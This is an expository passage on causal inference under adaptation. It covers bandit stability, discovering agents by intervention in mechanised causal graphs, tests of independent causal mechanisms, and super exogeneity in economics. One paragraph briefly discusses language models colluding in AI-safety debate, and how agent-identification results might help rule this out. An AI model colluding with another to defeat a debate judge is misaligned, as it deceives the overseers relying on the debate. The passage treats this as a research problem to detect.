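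The size of the bonus explains the difference. Suppose two identical arms have rewards with variance 1, and the program has pulled one of them 2,500 times out of a planned 10,000. That arm's bonus is about 4.3 standard errors under UCB-1 and 0.8 under MOSS. Chance differences between the arms' averages are often about one standard error, so under MOSS they can determine which arm gets most of the remaining pulls. In Praharaj and Khamaru's simulations with 10,000 pulls, ordinary confidence intervals missed the true mean far too often for every unstable algorithm. According to Praharaj and Khamaru, it is still an open question whether an algorithm that relies on such bonuses can be stable and also have the best possible worst-case regret.

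Thompson sampling, another popular method, has a similar weakness. For each arm, the program draws a random number from a normal distribution centred on the arm's average, with variance 1/n, where n is the number of times the arm has been pulled. It then pulls the arm with the highest draw. Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, explain the problem using two arms with the same true mean. If arm 1's average happens to be higher by one standard error of the difference, the program chooses arm 1 with probability Φ(1) ≈ 0.84, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is the same after a hundred pulls or a million, so luck continues to influence how the program divides its pulls.

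To address this, Yan and Zhong multiply the variance of the random draws by a factor σ that grows slowly with T. The probability then becomes Φ(1/√σ). With 10,000 pulls and the value of σ that they recommend, about 10.4, it falls from 0.84 to 0.62, so a lucky arm gains much less. They prove that this makes the algorithm stable for any fixed number of arms, even if several are equally good, and that adding a bonus to each arm's average also works. In simulations with six arms, three of them tied for best, the ordinary 95% intervals for one of the best arms then contained its true mean close to 95% of the time. The change makes the algorithm pull inferior arms more often, but the increase in regret was moderate.

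In contextual bandits, the program sees some information before each choice, such as a patient's age. *Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity* (2025) considers the case in which the expected reward is a linear function of d such features. It reports that confidence intervals that must allow for the worst kinds of adaptive sampling have to widen by a factor of order √(d log T), where T is the number of choices, while a stable algorithm avoids this widening. With ten features and 10,000 choices, √(d log T) is about 9.6. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) studies regularization, which limits how strongly an algorithm responds to its data, as a way to achieve stability.

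All these remedies have to be in place before data collection starts, so someone who receives an old log from an unstable algorithm can't add a bonus. They could instead use an interval that remains valid at every point in the experiment, whatever rule chose the pulls, but Praharaj and Khamaru note that such intervals are often much wider than those that stability allows. They could also use inverse-probability weights if the log includes the probabilities and none of them is zero. The stability results cover only bandits with a fixed number of arms or a linear reward, so they offer no guarantee for a neural network that learns from millions of screens and may never see the same state twice.

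## Finding agents by experiment

Even a complete log shows only what happened under the rules in force at the time. An experimenter can change one rule, hold all but one of the others fixed, and see whether that one changes. Kenton and colleagues use this idea in an algorithm that finds the arrows of a mechanised causal graph. A second algorithm uses the arrows to identify which variables are decisions and what those decisions are for.

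### One variable at a time

To test for an arrow from W to V, the experimenter sets every variable except V and then changes W alone. If

P(V | do(W = w, others = y)) ≠ P(V | do(W = w′, others = y))

for any values w, w′ and y, there is an arrow W → V. Repeating the test for every ordered pair gives the whole graph, even if it has loops. The method doesn't need faithfulness either. In the house with a thermostat, someone who fixed the weather and changed the heating would see the temperature change, because nothing would be left to cancel the heating's effect.

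The mouse on the ice chooses a side (D), ends up somewhere (X) and gets the cheese or doesn't (U). Adding the three mechanism variables gives six variables, so there are 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs to test.

| Arrows tested | Pairs | Arrows found |
|---|---|---|
| Between ordinary variables | 6 | D → X, X → U |
| From a mechanism to an ordinary variable | 9 | D̃ → D, X̃ → X, Ũ → U |
| From an ordinary variable to a mechanism | 9 | None |
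| Between mechanisms | 6 | X̃ → D̃, Ũ → D̃ |

There is no arrow D → U because, once the experimenter has fixed where the mouse ends up, the mouse's choice doesn't affect whether it gets the cheese. The arrows Ũ → D̃ and X̃ → D̃ appear, as before, when the experimenter either moves the cheese or changes the ice in every run, holds the other fixed, and waits for the mouse to learn.

The third row has to be empty, because interventions on ordinary variables are post-policy and give the mouse no chance to adapt. If the algorithm finds an arrow from an ordinary variable to a mechanism, it stops and reports an error. A language model that changed its policy halfway through a task would cause this error.

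### What the tests cost

In reply to a reader, Zachary Kenton roughly estimated that the procedure's running time grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow this way, but each pair may need many experiments, because an arrow is absent only if V does not respond under any setting of the other variables.

Suppose the mouse's rule is either always to choose left or always to choose right. The ice can follow any of four fixed rules: the mouse goes where it chose, goes to the opposite side, always slides left or always slides right. The cheese can be on the right, on the left, on both sides or on neither. Even in this example, there are 640 different conditions in which the experimenter sets five variables and leaves the sixth free.

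An experimenter can skip most of the conditions. Interventions on single runs don't affect the mechanisms, so testing the six pairs of mechanisms takes only 32 conditions. But a chain of ten two-valued variables would need about 1.4 million, even with this shortcut. Kenton and colleagues note that faster discovery algorithms could replace theirs, but would require further assumptions.

Chance adds to the cost. Two mice trained under identical conditions may end up with slightly different rules, so the experimenter needs several mice in each condition to tell a response from an accident. Of the mouse's 30 possible arrows, 23 are absent. With one independent test for each at the 5% level, the chance of drawing at least one false arrow would be

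1 − 0.95²³ ≈ 0.69

and a full search makes many more comparisons than that.

Every combination of settings must also be possible. If one variable recorded which square the cheese was in and another recorded whether it was on the right, nobody could change the first while holding the second fixed. Kenton and colleagues therefore advise modellers to choose variables that are logically independent.

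### What the mouse wants

The mouse's rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse cares about the ice only because it affects its chances of getting the cheese. To capture this difference, the algorithm marks some arrows between mechanisms as terminal. An arrow W̃ → Ṽ is terminal if it passes two tests:

1. Ṽ still responds to W̃ when W no longer affects anything else.
2. Ṽ stops responding to W̃ when V no longer affects anything else.

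The experimenter cuts a variable off from the variables it affects by giving each of them a new rule that ignores it. The change must apply to every run so that an agent can learn about it.

To apply the first test to the ice, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, for example by feeding the mouse in half of the runs wherever it goes. The mouse's expected utility is then 0.5 on any ice, so it has no reason to respond to changes in p, and the arrow X̃ → D̃ is not terminal. The cheese passes the first test automatically, because U affects nothing else in the model. For the second test, the experimenter can make the floor carry the mouse left or right at random, whatever it chose. Both choices then have an expected utility of 0.5 wherever the cheese is, and the mouse stops responding to the cheese's location. The arrow Ũ → D̃ is therefore terminal.

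The other algorithm labels a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. This correctly makes D a decision, U a utility and X neither. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them, directly or through other decisions and utilities. If no mechanism in a system responds to another, there are no terminal arrows and the output is an ordinary causal graph.

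Kenton and colleagues also give an algorithm for the reverse direction. A modeller who has drawn the decisions and utilities can use s-reachability to predict which mechanisms should respond to which, and then test those predictions. A graph of decisions and utilities cannot represent some information, such as how the recommender's formula for predicted clicks depends on its users.

Drawing the mechanisms can also clarify what information a program has when it chooses. Suppose a delivery robot gains 10 by taking a short cut and 6 by taking the road, but a human sometimes stops it on the short cut, and it then gains nothing. If the human stops it half the time, the short cut is worth 5 on average and the robot should take the road. If the human stops it one time in five, the short cut is worth 8 and the robot should take it. The robot's decision rule therefore depends on how often the human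 intervenes, although the robot chooses before it can observe whether the human will intervene this time. Kenton and colleagues point out that Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt's earlier graph of such a system put the decision rule among the ordinary variables, so a reader could think the program observed the human's intervention before choosing.

### The correctness theorem

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure identifies every decision and utility, and assigns each to the right agent, under five assumptions:

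1. Each agent's decisions affect its own utilities, these decisions and utilities form one connected group, and no two agents share a utility.
2. Whatever the experimenter changes, every agent adopts a policy that is best in every situation, given the policies of the others.
3. An agent that has several equally good policies always picks the same one.
4. Only the mechanisms of decisions have incoming terminal arrows.
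5. The experimenter can make each variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

The proof that the procedure misses no decision uses the easiest possible version of the agent's problem. For the mouse, this means removing the ice and always putting the cheese on the right, then always on the left. Any mouse that can learn at all will switch sides, so the experimenter draws the arrow. An agent that does badly on difficult problems can still pass this test. It is harder to guarantee that the procedure adds no false arrows, because an agent that changes its rule for no reason in even one experiment can produce one.

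The procedure can detect a decision under weaker conditions. The model must include the utility or a variable on the causal path to it, this variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour, and the experimenter must be able to change the best policy in a way that the agent can learn about. But under these conditions, the procedure may also mislabel other variables as decisions.

Kenton and colleagues regard the first assumption as the most restrictive, since it excludes systems that a modeller might well want to study. The fifth may be harder to satisfy in practice, because few experimenters can make a variable depend on its causes in any way they like, except in a computer simulation.

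### Actors and critics

Many reinforcement learning systems have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. In the one-step version that Kenton and colleagues analyze, the actor chooses A, which affects a state S, which affects the reward R. The critic's output Q lists a predicted reward for every action, and Y is its prediction for the action taken. The actor's utility is Y, and the critic's is

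W = −(R − Y)²

which is highest when the prediction matches the reward.

As an illustration, let the actor choose between two levers. The first lights a lamp 20% of the time and the second lights it 80% of the time. A reward follows 90% of the time if the lamp is lit and 10% if it isn't. A well-trained critic predicts

first lever: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

second lever: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

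so the actor pulls the second. If somebody swaps the levers' effects on the lamp and both parts relearn, the predictions swap too, and the actor pulls the first. But if the experimenter holds the critic's predictions at 0.26 and 0.74, the actor keeps pulling the second lever and gets a reward only 26% of the time. The experiment thus reveals an arrow S̃ → Q̃ and an arrow Q̃ → Ã, but none directly from S̃ to Ã.

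In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, questioned a common way of working out from such graphs what a system is trying to influence. The method is to look for variables on a path from an agent's decision to its utility. It gives a clearly wrong answer if we make the seemingly reasonable choice to treat the critic as the only agent and the actor as a device that follows its advice. The only path from the critic's decision to its utility is then Q → Y → W. Neither the lamp nor the reward is on that path, so the system appears to have no reason to influence either, even though the system as a whole pulls whichever lever is more likely to light the lamp.

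The algorithms avoid the mistake because they find a terminal arrow Ỹ → Ã, which makes the actor an agent too. That doesn't yet explain what the two agents do together, and looking for paths works only in systems with one agent. Kenton and colleagues suggest a coarser graph, A → S → R, with a single agent whose utility is the reward. In this graph, the lamp and the reward both lie on the path from the decision to the utility.

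### Two cases the procedure gets wrong

The procedure can miss an agent that gets what it wants only by influencing other agents. For example, a parent wants a tidy room and decides at the end of each day whether to pay the child, who has already tidied or not. Paying can't make the room tidier that day, but a habit of paying for tidy rooms can make it tidier in future, once the child has learned of the habit. To test whether the parent's rule responds to what makes the parent happy, the experimenter must hold the child's rule fixed, and then no payment rule can affect the room. The parent's rule therefore doesn't respond, and the procedure fails to identify the payment as an agent's decision.

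This mistake comes from holding everything else fixed, which is also what makes the method work. The theorem's second and third assumptions also exclude parents who think ahead in this way, since all payment rules are equally good if the child's rule can't change. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to influence their utility through their rules. This is a serious gap, because promises, threats and reputations all work like the parent's payments.

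The other case is a game in which a robot helps a human. Both have the same utility, but only the human knows what she wants. The robot sees what she does. According to Kenton and colleagues, the first algorithm finds the correct arrows, but these connect every decision to the same utility, so the second algorithm identifies a single agent. They suggest that a condition on memory might separate the human from the robot. A single agent would not normally forget its own preferences between decisions, whereas the robot never knew the human's.

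Jørgensen and colleagues give a simpler example. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both get 1 if they both choose 0, both get 2 if they both choose 1, and neither gets anything if they choose differently. If both are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 for each. Treating the two as one agent therefore leads to a false prediction, even though they want the same thing.

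### When a group is one agent

For Jørgensen and colleagues, a group counts as one agent when a simpler model, with a single agent in place of the group, correctly predicts what the group does. The simpler model needs a translation τ from detailed outcomes to summary outcomes, and a translation ω from detailed interventions to summary interventions. It is valid if

P(τ(V) after intervention y) = P(V* after intervention ω(y))

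for every intervention y that ω covers, where V stands for the detailed variables and V* for the summary ones. In words, intervening on the detailed system and then summarizing the outcome must give the same result as intervening on the summary.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the coarser graph of the actor-critic system, which Kenton and colleagues had offered without a proof, meets this condition. In the lever example, the single agent pulls the second lever, switches when somebody swaps the lamp's behaviour, and gets a reward 74% of the time in both cases, just as the actor and critic do together. But whether the pair is one agent depends on which interventions an experimenter might make, because the coarser model has no variable for the critic and so doesn't cover interventions on it. If someone freezes the critic's predictions before swapping the lamp's behaviour, the pair gets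 a reward 26% of the time, whereas a single agent would have switched levers.

It also depends on how the members reason. The two agents may get stuck at 0 because each takes the other's choice as given. If each instead expected the other to adapt to its own choice, both would choose 1, and a one-agent model would predict their behaviour correctly.

Jørgensen and colleagues also show how to rule out a collective agent. They call an agent non-trivial if its behaviour differs between settings of the other mechanisms. If the rules of a group's members never respond to any other rule, the group is not an agent of this kind. The result requires that every intervention in the simpler model correspond to one in the detailed model, and that the simpler model keep all the information about the direct causes of the group's behaviour.

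Whether a system seems to adapt can depend on what information the simpler model records. Suppose every thermostat in a town switches on the heating below 20 degrees. If the model records the exact outdoor temperature, the town's rule never changes. If the model records only whether it is summer or winter, the town will heat more during a run of colder winters and may seem to have adapted, even though no thermostat has changed its rule.

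One possible use is in AI safety via debate, in which language models argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. The method fails if the debaters collude, and Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like theirs could help to rule out collusion. So far, the result covers only members whose rules are independent, so it does not apply to debaters that have adapted to each other in training.

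### Countries that vote

To measure how closely a group resembles one agent, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizen i of country c has the utility

a·q_c − b·q_c² − d·Q²

where q_c is the country's own pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. An intervention lowers a for each citizen by some amount, as a tax or a campaign might.

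The simpler model treats each country as one agent with a utility of the same form. In equilibrium, its pollution is

q_c = α_c/2 − δ_c·Q

where α_c measures how much the country gains from polluting and δ_c how much it minds the world's total, both relative to b. A neural network learned from 1,000 interventions how changes in the citizens' preferences affect α_c. Jørgensen and colleagues then tested the model on 500 new interventions and compared it with a baseline that always predicts the outcome without any intervention.

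| Voting rule | Mean absolute error of the model | Mean absolute error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty their best choice, and the country picks the level that maximizes their total utility. This utility has exactly the assumed form, so the error of 0.062 comes from the learning and not from the country failing to act as one agent. The median vote does not guarantee that the country maximizes such a utility, but the model still removes 89% of the baseline's error. Under the last rule, a citizen drawn at random decides for the country, and the model does 9% worse than the baseline.

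Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that thinking of countries as agents works well for the first two rules. The numbers support a weaker conclusion. Whatever levels of pollution the countries choose, setting

α_c = 2(q_c + δ_c·Q)

makes the formula reproduce them exactly. The network sees the interventions on all 1,000 citizens and can pick a new α_c each time, so it could in principle fit any voting rule whose outcome depends on those interventions alone, however pointless the outcome. A low error therefore shows that a country is predictable, which is not enough to show that it has a goal.

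The random dictator fails this test because the outcome depends on a draw that isn't given to the network, even though each dictator responds rationally to the other countries. A stricter test would hold the preferences of one country's citizens fixed, change preferences abroad, and check whether that country's pollution, plotted against the world total, always stays on the same straight line. Jørgensen and colleagues use ten such interventions per country to estimate δ_c for the first two rules, so they could easily run this test in their simulation. They present the example as a proof of concept and acknowledge that its assumptions are unrealistic.

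Their models also describe only the equilibrium that agents reach, not how they reach it. Programs that learn at the same time can cycle through policies in response to one another without ever settling. Neither this theory nor Kenton and colleagues' procedure specifies what an experimenter should then record as a program's rule.

### Are the mechanisms real?

Roman Leventov objects that if nobody can intervene on a mechanism, and it can be observed only through the variable it governs, then it is a product of the modeller's imagination and "can be anything". He thinks Kenton and colleagues switch between mathematical models or simulations, where somebody has specified every mechanism, and the real world, where nobody has. In his view, many mechanism variables stand for the modeller's or the mouse's beliefs about how the world works. The arrows should then run from the ordinary variables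 to the mechanisms, because the mouse forms its beliefs by observing the ice and the cheese.

Data limit what a rule can be even if nobody can change it, so "can be anything" goes too far. Someone who watches a mouse go right in 90 of 100 runs has learned a lot about its rule. But the objection is right about the arrows between mechanisms. An arrow Ũ → D̃ is a claim about what the mouse would do if the cheese moved, and no number of runs with the cheese in one place can confirm or refute it. For the recommender, the crucial mechanism is how people's opinions change when they read an article. Nobody can simply set this for a whole population, so support for the arrow from it to the system's policy has to come from knowing how engineers built the system.

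Kenton and colleagues advise that it should be clear how to measure and set every mechanism. Leventov agrees but thinks that much of the paper contradicts this advice. Everitt replied to a related objection that a repeated game supplies the mechanisms naturally, because a rule is then what stays the same from one round to the next. This works for the mouse and for many computer programs, but less well for a decision that somebody makes only once, such as whether to emigrate.

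Before the algorithms can be applied, the variables have to be divided into ordinary ones and mechanisms, and Ryan Carey's doubt about what counts as a policy concerns this step. In the same comment on Kenton and colleagues' summary, he says we would also need to know which of a policy's causes represent the agent's influence on the world. If an ant fights for its nest, for example, we would need to know whether its decision comes from a representation of a desire to save the queen, and how accurate its beliefs about the battle must be. Carey concludes that the definition shows how hard it is to identify agents more than it shows how to identify them.

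Everitt largely accepts that the algorithms are not yet practical. He thinks the work is valuable mainly because it clarifies how concepts such as influence, incentive and agency are related, and wrote that whether practical algorithms exist is "almost irrelevant". When Leventov pointed out that the paper repeatedly refers to experiments and real systems, Everitt conceded that this was slightly too strong. He cares that somebody could run the experiment in principle, because this gives a definite meaning to the claim that something is an agent.

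That is a reasonable defence of the definition, and the actor-critic example supports it. Asking what the actor would do if the critic's predictions changed was enough to find the mistake in the graph, without training a system. But a thought experiment can only draw out what people already know about a system. It won't reveal an agent that nobody suspected, which is when a method of discovery would be most useful.

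### Where the experiments are possible

The experiments are easiest to run in computer simulations. An engineer can change the ice or the cheese, retrain the program from the beginning and compare the policies, and can do this for all 32 of the mouse's conditions. Retraining is necessary because a frozen policy would not respond to the changes. Each condition also needs enough training for the policy to settle, or a slow learner will look like something that doesn't adapt.

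Nobody is likely to retrain a large language model dozens of times for this purpose. But if the model adapts through its context, an experimenter can start each condition with an empty record, change what a command does, and see whether the model's choices change over repeated attempts. Kwon and colleagues' experiment with inverted scores was close to this. To check for a terminal arrow as well, the experimenter would need a condition in which the model's choices had no effect on the outcome.

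Language models might also run such experiments themselves. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they can recover a hidden, randomly generated structural causal model, including its equations. They recovered the structure more accurately when they combined observation with intervention, and even strong language models struggled with interventions alone. A major weakness was stopping too early, though having them check their conclusions for consistency helped. A script can test every pair in a small causal model without having to judge which tests to run or when to stop. A larger system would need an experimenter that can choose a few informative tests out of millions and doesn't stop after the first plausible graph.

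People are in one way easier to experiment on than programs because, as Kenton and colleagues note, we can tell them that the consequences of an action have changed instead of waiting for them to find out. The experiment then measures their response to the announcement, which is the same as their response to the change only if they believe and understand the announcement. In a laboratory, volunteers could play the firm that hires graduates while a computer plays the workers by a fixed rule. The experimenter could then vary only the share of hard workers.

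No government can do this with a real labour market, because it would have to change how many people are hard-working while stopping them from changing their minds about university. Real reforms let everybody adapt at once, so researchers can't tell from them whether firms responded to the reform itself or to workers' responses to it.

A government can still ask a smaller question, such as whether landlords' rents respond to a housing subsidy. It could introduce the subsidy in randomly chosen towns, wait a few years and compare how landlords set rents there and elsewhere. This would show whether the landlords' rule had changed. To show that the arrow was terminal, the government would also have to find out whether landlords still responded when the rents they charged had no effect on their income.

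## Testing whether mechanisms vary together across data sources

A government that can't run such experiments may still have records from hundreds of hospitals, schools or towns. Under ICM, how freely a hospital prescribes a medicine shouldn't help to predict how well the medicine works there. A researcher can check this without intervening, but the result is hard to interpret. When mechanisms vary together, statisticians tend to suspect a hidden confounder, while economists tend to suspect that people have adapted.

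### Comparing coefficients across hospitals

Karlsson and Krijthe designed their test for records of a treatment, an outcome and some measured factors from several data sources. These could be the separate studies in a meta-analysis, or the schools in a single study of students. In each source s, the researcher fits two models:

treatment = ω_s · (features of the measured factors)

outcome = γ_s · (features of the measured factors and the treatment)

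The features might be the factors and their squares. Every source has the same features, and only the coefficients ω and γ differ. If the treatment is a yes-or-no choice, the treatment model predicts its log-odds instead.

The researcher then calculates the covariance Σᵢⱼ, across sources, of each treatment coefficient i with each outcome coefficient j, and combines them all into one number:

T = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ Σᵢⱼ²)

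If the coefficients are independent, T should be close to zero. To see how large T gets by chance, the researcher repeatedly shuffles the sources, pairing one hospital's treatment coefficients with another hospital's outcome coefficients, which removes any real link between them. The test rejects independence at the 5% level if the real T is larger than 95% of the shuffled values.

Shuffling alone doesn't account for error in the estimated coefficients. Karlsson and Krijthe therefore resample the patients within each hospital, with replacement, and refit both models before each of 1,000 shuffles. Without this bootstrap step, the test gave too many false alarms, even with larger samples.

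### How a hidden factor links the coefficients

Suppose that many hospitals follow the earlier model of severity S, dose D and recovery R, except that each has its own level of prescribing, a:

D := a + S + U₂,  R := D − 3S + U₃

The average severity, m, also differs between hospitals, and a and m vary independently.

If the records include severity, a appears in the treatment model and nothing varies in the outcome model, so the test has nothing to find. If the records leave severity out, the fitted models are

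E[D] = a + m

E[R | D] = 1.5(a − m) − 0.5D

and both intercepts depend on a and m. In a hospital that prescribes freely, a given dose is a sign of a milder case, and milder cases recover better. If only a varies between hospitals, the two intercepts rise and fall together. If only m varies, they move in opposite directions.

Karlsson and Krijthe prove that ω and γ are independent if the usual conditions for estimating effects hold in every source, the mechanisms vary independently, and the fitted models have the right form. A rejection of independence therefore means that at least one of these three assumptions is false. For linear models with normal noise, they also state that the coefficients are dependent if and only if a hidden factor confounds the treatment and outcome in every source. This result requires either the prescribing rule or the distribution of the hidden factor to differ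 between sources. If only the medicine's effect differs, the test can't detect the confounder.

The converse is too strong as stated. In the example above, the covariance of the two intercepts is

1.5 × (variance of a − variance of m)

which is zero if a and m vary equally. If they are also normally distributed, a + m and a − m are fully independent, although severity confounds every hospital. The proof shows that both sets of coefficients depend on the same underlying quantities, but this does not guarantee that they depend on each other. An exact balance would be a coincidence, like the cancellations that faithfulness rules out. A rough balance is less unlikely and would leave little for the test to detect. Karlsson and Krijthe advise researchers who don't reject independence to consider the assumptions to hold, which seems too generous.

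### Simulations and invented treatments

To see how the test performs, Karlsson and Krijthe simulated 100 sources with 100 people each, and repeated this 250 times. The table shows how often the test rejected independence. Each range covers both simulations where the outcome's baseline was the same in every source and simulations where it differed between sources.

| Data and fitted models | No hidden confounder | Hidden confounder |
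|---|---|---|
| Linear data, linear models | 1% to 5% | 100% |
| Cubic data, cubic models | 0% to 4% | 100% |
| Cubic data, linear models | 62% to 65% | 53% to 60% |

The test works very well when its models have the right form. Otherwise, it rejects slightly less often when there is a confounder than when there isn't, so a rejection isn't evidence of confounding. Researchers rarely know the right form for data from real hospitals. They can choose a more flexible model, but Karlsson and Krijthe found that this makes confounders harder to detect unless each source includes more people.

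An older kind of test assumes that people with the same measured factors would respond to a treatment the same way in every source, and treats any difference between sources as evidence of confounding. On linear data without a confounder, one version gave false alarms 4% of the time when this assumption held and 81% when the baseline differed between sources. Karlsson and Krijthe's test allows such differences as long as they are unrelated to differences in treatment. The older test did better with few sources, because the newer one compares sets of coefficients and gets only one set from each source. For the same reason, adding sources improved the newer test more quickly than adding people to each source.

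Karlsson and Krijthe also used records of twins born in the United States between 1989 and 1991, treating each state of birth as a data source. They took nine facts about each birth, such as the father's age and the number of prenatal visits. They then used a quadratic formula to generate an artificial treatment and outcome from five of these facts, chosen at random. When they hid some of the five, their test detected the confounding more often than the two alternatives they tried. It gave false alarms less than 5% of the time when they hid none.

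The twin data provide realistic measured factors, but not a realistic treatment. The computer drew the differences between states at random, which guaranteed that ICM held. The study therefore can't show how the test performs when somebody chose a treatment because of its effect. Karlsson and Krijthe say that their method is "not a silver bullet" and that its value depends on how plausible ICM is. Doctors and teachers usually have some idea of what works, so ICM is doubtful in the hospitals and schools where Karlsson and Krijthe propose using the test.

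### Measuring how strong the confounding is

Reddy and Balasubramanian use differences between sources to measure the strength of confounding between two variables. Each of their three measures has the form

1 − e^(−I)

where I is an amount of information that should be zero if there is no confounding, so the measure runs from 0 to 1.

One measure compares observation with intervention by calculating two distances and taking the smaller. For a dose D and a recovery score R, the first distance is between P(R | D) and P(R | do(D)), and the second is between P(D | R) and P(D | do(R)). If the dose affects recovery and nothing confounds them, recovery scores at a given dose have the same distribution whether the dose was observed or set, so the smaller distance is zero. A confounder makes both distances positive. To calculate the measure, a researcher needs some sources in which somebody set the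 dose and others in which somebody set the recovery score without changing the dose. It is hard to imagine how a hospital could set a recovery score in this way.

The researcher can calculate another measure without such experiments, by selecting sources in which the mechanisms of both variables seem to have changed, averaging each variable in each source, and measuring the mutual information between the two sets of averages. This relies on the assumption of sparse mechanism shifts, which says that mechanisms seldom change. Two mechanisms will then seldom change in the same source by coincidence, so a shift in a hidden common cause is a more likely explanation. If the researcher already knows which variable affects the other, a third measure also uses the average of the effect given its cause.

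Reddy and Balasubramanian tested the measures on random graphs of 10 to 25 variables and detected between 72% and 100% of the confounded pairs. But in graphs with ten variables, about a third of the pairs they flagged were not confounded, and increasing the records per source from 100 to 500 made little difference. In a simpler simulation, the error in an estimated effect was between 0.23 and 0.57 before adjusting for the confounder and 0.06 or less afterward.

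In the random graphs, each source came from an intervention on a single variable, so these simulations had no adapting agents either. Reddy and Balasubramanian acknowledge that their measures can disagree about the same pair of variables and may require many sources, and they leave applying them to real data for later work. Adapting agents would undermine the reasoning about coincidence, because if doctors change how they prescribe when a medicine changes, two mechanisms will often change together without any hidden common cause.

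### Twenty hospitals without a confounder

To see how an agent can look like a hidden confounder, consider twenty hospitals that use the same medicine. Its effect on recovery is 0 in the first hospital, 0.1 in the second, and so on up to 1.9 in the last, perhaps because their patients differ in age. Each hospital has learned roughly how well the medicine works on its own patients, and treats a share of them equal to

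0.2 + 0.3 × effect

so the share runs from 20% to 77%. Within each hospital, a lottery decides who gets the medicine. Untreated patients recover equally well everywhere.

Nothing about a patient influences the lottery, so unconfoundedness holds in every hospital, and comparing treated with untreated patients gives an unbiased estimate of each hospital's effect. But the share of patients treated and the effect rise together across hospitals, with a correlation of 1. With 100 patients in each hospital and a variance of 1 in recovery, the estimated shares and effects would have a correlation of about 0.9. Shuffling twenty hospitals produces a correlation stronger than 0.44, in either direction, only 5% of the time, so Karlsson and Krijthe's test will almost certainly reject independence. Using the log-odds of treatment instead of the share would make no difference, because the log-odds also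 rise with the effect.

The ICM assumption failed because each hospital adjusted its prescribing to the medicine's effect. A researcher who took the rejection as evidence of confounding would discard twenty good estimates.

The dependence does cause a problem if the researcher pools the records and ignores which hospital they came from. The average effect across hospitals of equal size is 0.95. Hospitals where the medicine works well contribute more treated patients, however, so the difference between all treated and all untreated patients is

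average of (share × effect) / average share = 0.5605 / 0.485 ≈ 1.16

The estimate of 1.16 is the correct effect on the patients who received the medicine, just as £2 was the correct effect of the training course on those who took it. The patients who did not receive it would have gained only 0.76 on average, so a government that extended the medicine to them and promised 1.16 would overstate the benefit by about half. Averaging the twenty estimates gives the correct effect for the whole population, 0.95.

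Reddy and Balasubramanian's measures give different results on this example. If there were very many hospitals like these, the share of treated patients would determine the average recovery exactly, and the measure based on averages would reach its maximum of 1. The measure that compares observation with intervention would be zero within each hospital, because the lottery already sets the treatment at random. It would correctly be positive in the pooled records, because the hospital a patient attends affects both the treatment and how well it works. The researcher can remove that confounding by recording the hospital. The researcher therefore needs the measure that requires interventions to avoid mistaking the hospitals' adaptation for a hidden confounder within them.

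### Super exogeneity

Economists usually have one country with a long history instead of twenty hospitals, so they compare periods. In 1983 Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard introduced a condition called super exogeneity, which concerns a variable y, such as unemployment, and an input z, such as inflation. Their approach splits the joint distribution in each period into

P(y | z, past; φ₁) · P(z | past; φ₂)

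where φ₁ and φ₂ are the parameters of the two parts. The input z is super exogenous if researchers can learn the effect they want from the equation for y without modelling z, and if φ₁ stays the same when φ₂ changes. The condition always refers to a particular class of changes, because no equation survives every possible change.

The requirement that φ₁ not respond to φ₂ is close to ICM's no-influence condition. Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2016), in *Policy Analysis, Forediction, and Forecast Failure*, say that a model can predict the results of a new policy only if the parameters of the policy and those of its target are not linked in the process that generates the data. They cite work on causal discovery that Schölkopf co-wrote.

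In the Phillips curve example, if average inflation rises from 2% to 6% and people come to expect it, the constant in the line fitted to the records rises from 6 to 8, while the slope stays at −0.5. A researcher who knows when inflation shifted can test for this change by adding to the unemployment equation a variable that is 0 before that date and 1 afterwards. Its coefficient will be 2. If people's behaviour had not adapted, it would be zero.

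Engle and Hendry published a more general test in 1993. They modelled how the mean and variance of the input changed over time, and checked whether these estimates helped to explain y once the equation already included the input itself. Hendry and Santos (2008), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, removed the need to know in advance when the shifts occurred. Their test has three steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts the input from the past. Add an indicator for every date, a variable that equals 1 on that date and 0 otherwise. Since there are as many indicators as dates, add them in two halves.
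2. Keep the indicators that are statistically significant. With 100 dates and a 1% level, about one will survive by chance.
3. Add the surviving indicators to the equation for y and test whether they matter there. If they do, reject super exogeneity.

*What Does it Take to Control Global Temperatures?* (2023) applies this method to a model of how economic policies affect the climate. We can use the model for a new policy only if the climate equations stay the same when the rules governing the economic variables change. At a 1% level, the search kept in the models of the inputs several variables for the effect of volcanic eruptions on the earth's energy balance, but kept none of them in the conditional model. The paper calls this a rejection of the hypothesis of no invariance, but the test only failed to reject invariance, which is weaker evidence. Invariance is still plausible, because the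 physics of the atmosphere doesn't depend on tax policy.

People may change their behavior when policy changes, as Lucas argued, but economists who tested for this seldom found it. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected all the articles in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's 1976 paper and found virtually no empirical evidence for his critique. They also tested super exogeneity in an equation for the demand for money in Britain, and concluded that the result refuted the critique for that equation. They reported that many other studies had refuted it for other economic relationships.

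### Why a test can miss adaptation

Several economists have since argued that the tests are too weak to support this conclusion. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, simulated an economy in which people adapt to policy and the effect is large. The super exogeneity test could not detect this effect in samples of the size economists usually have.

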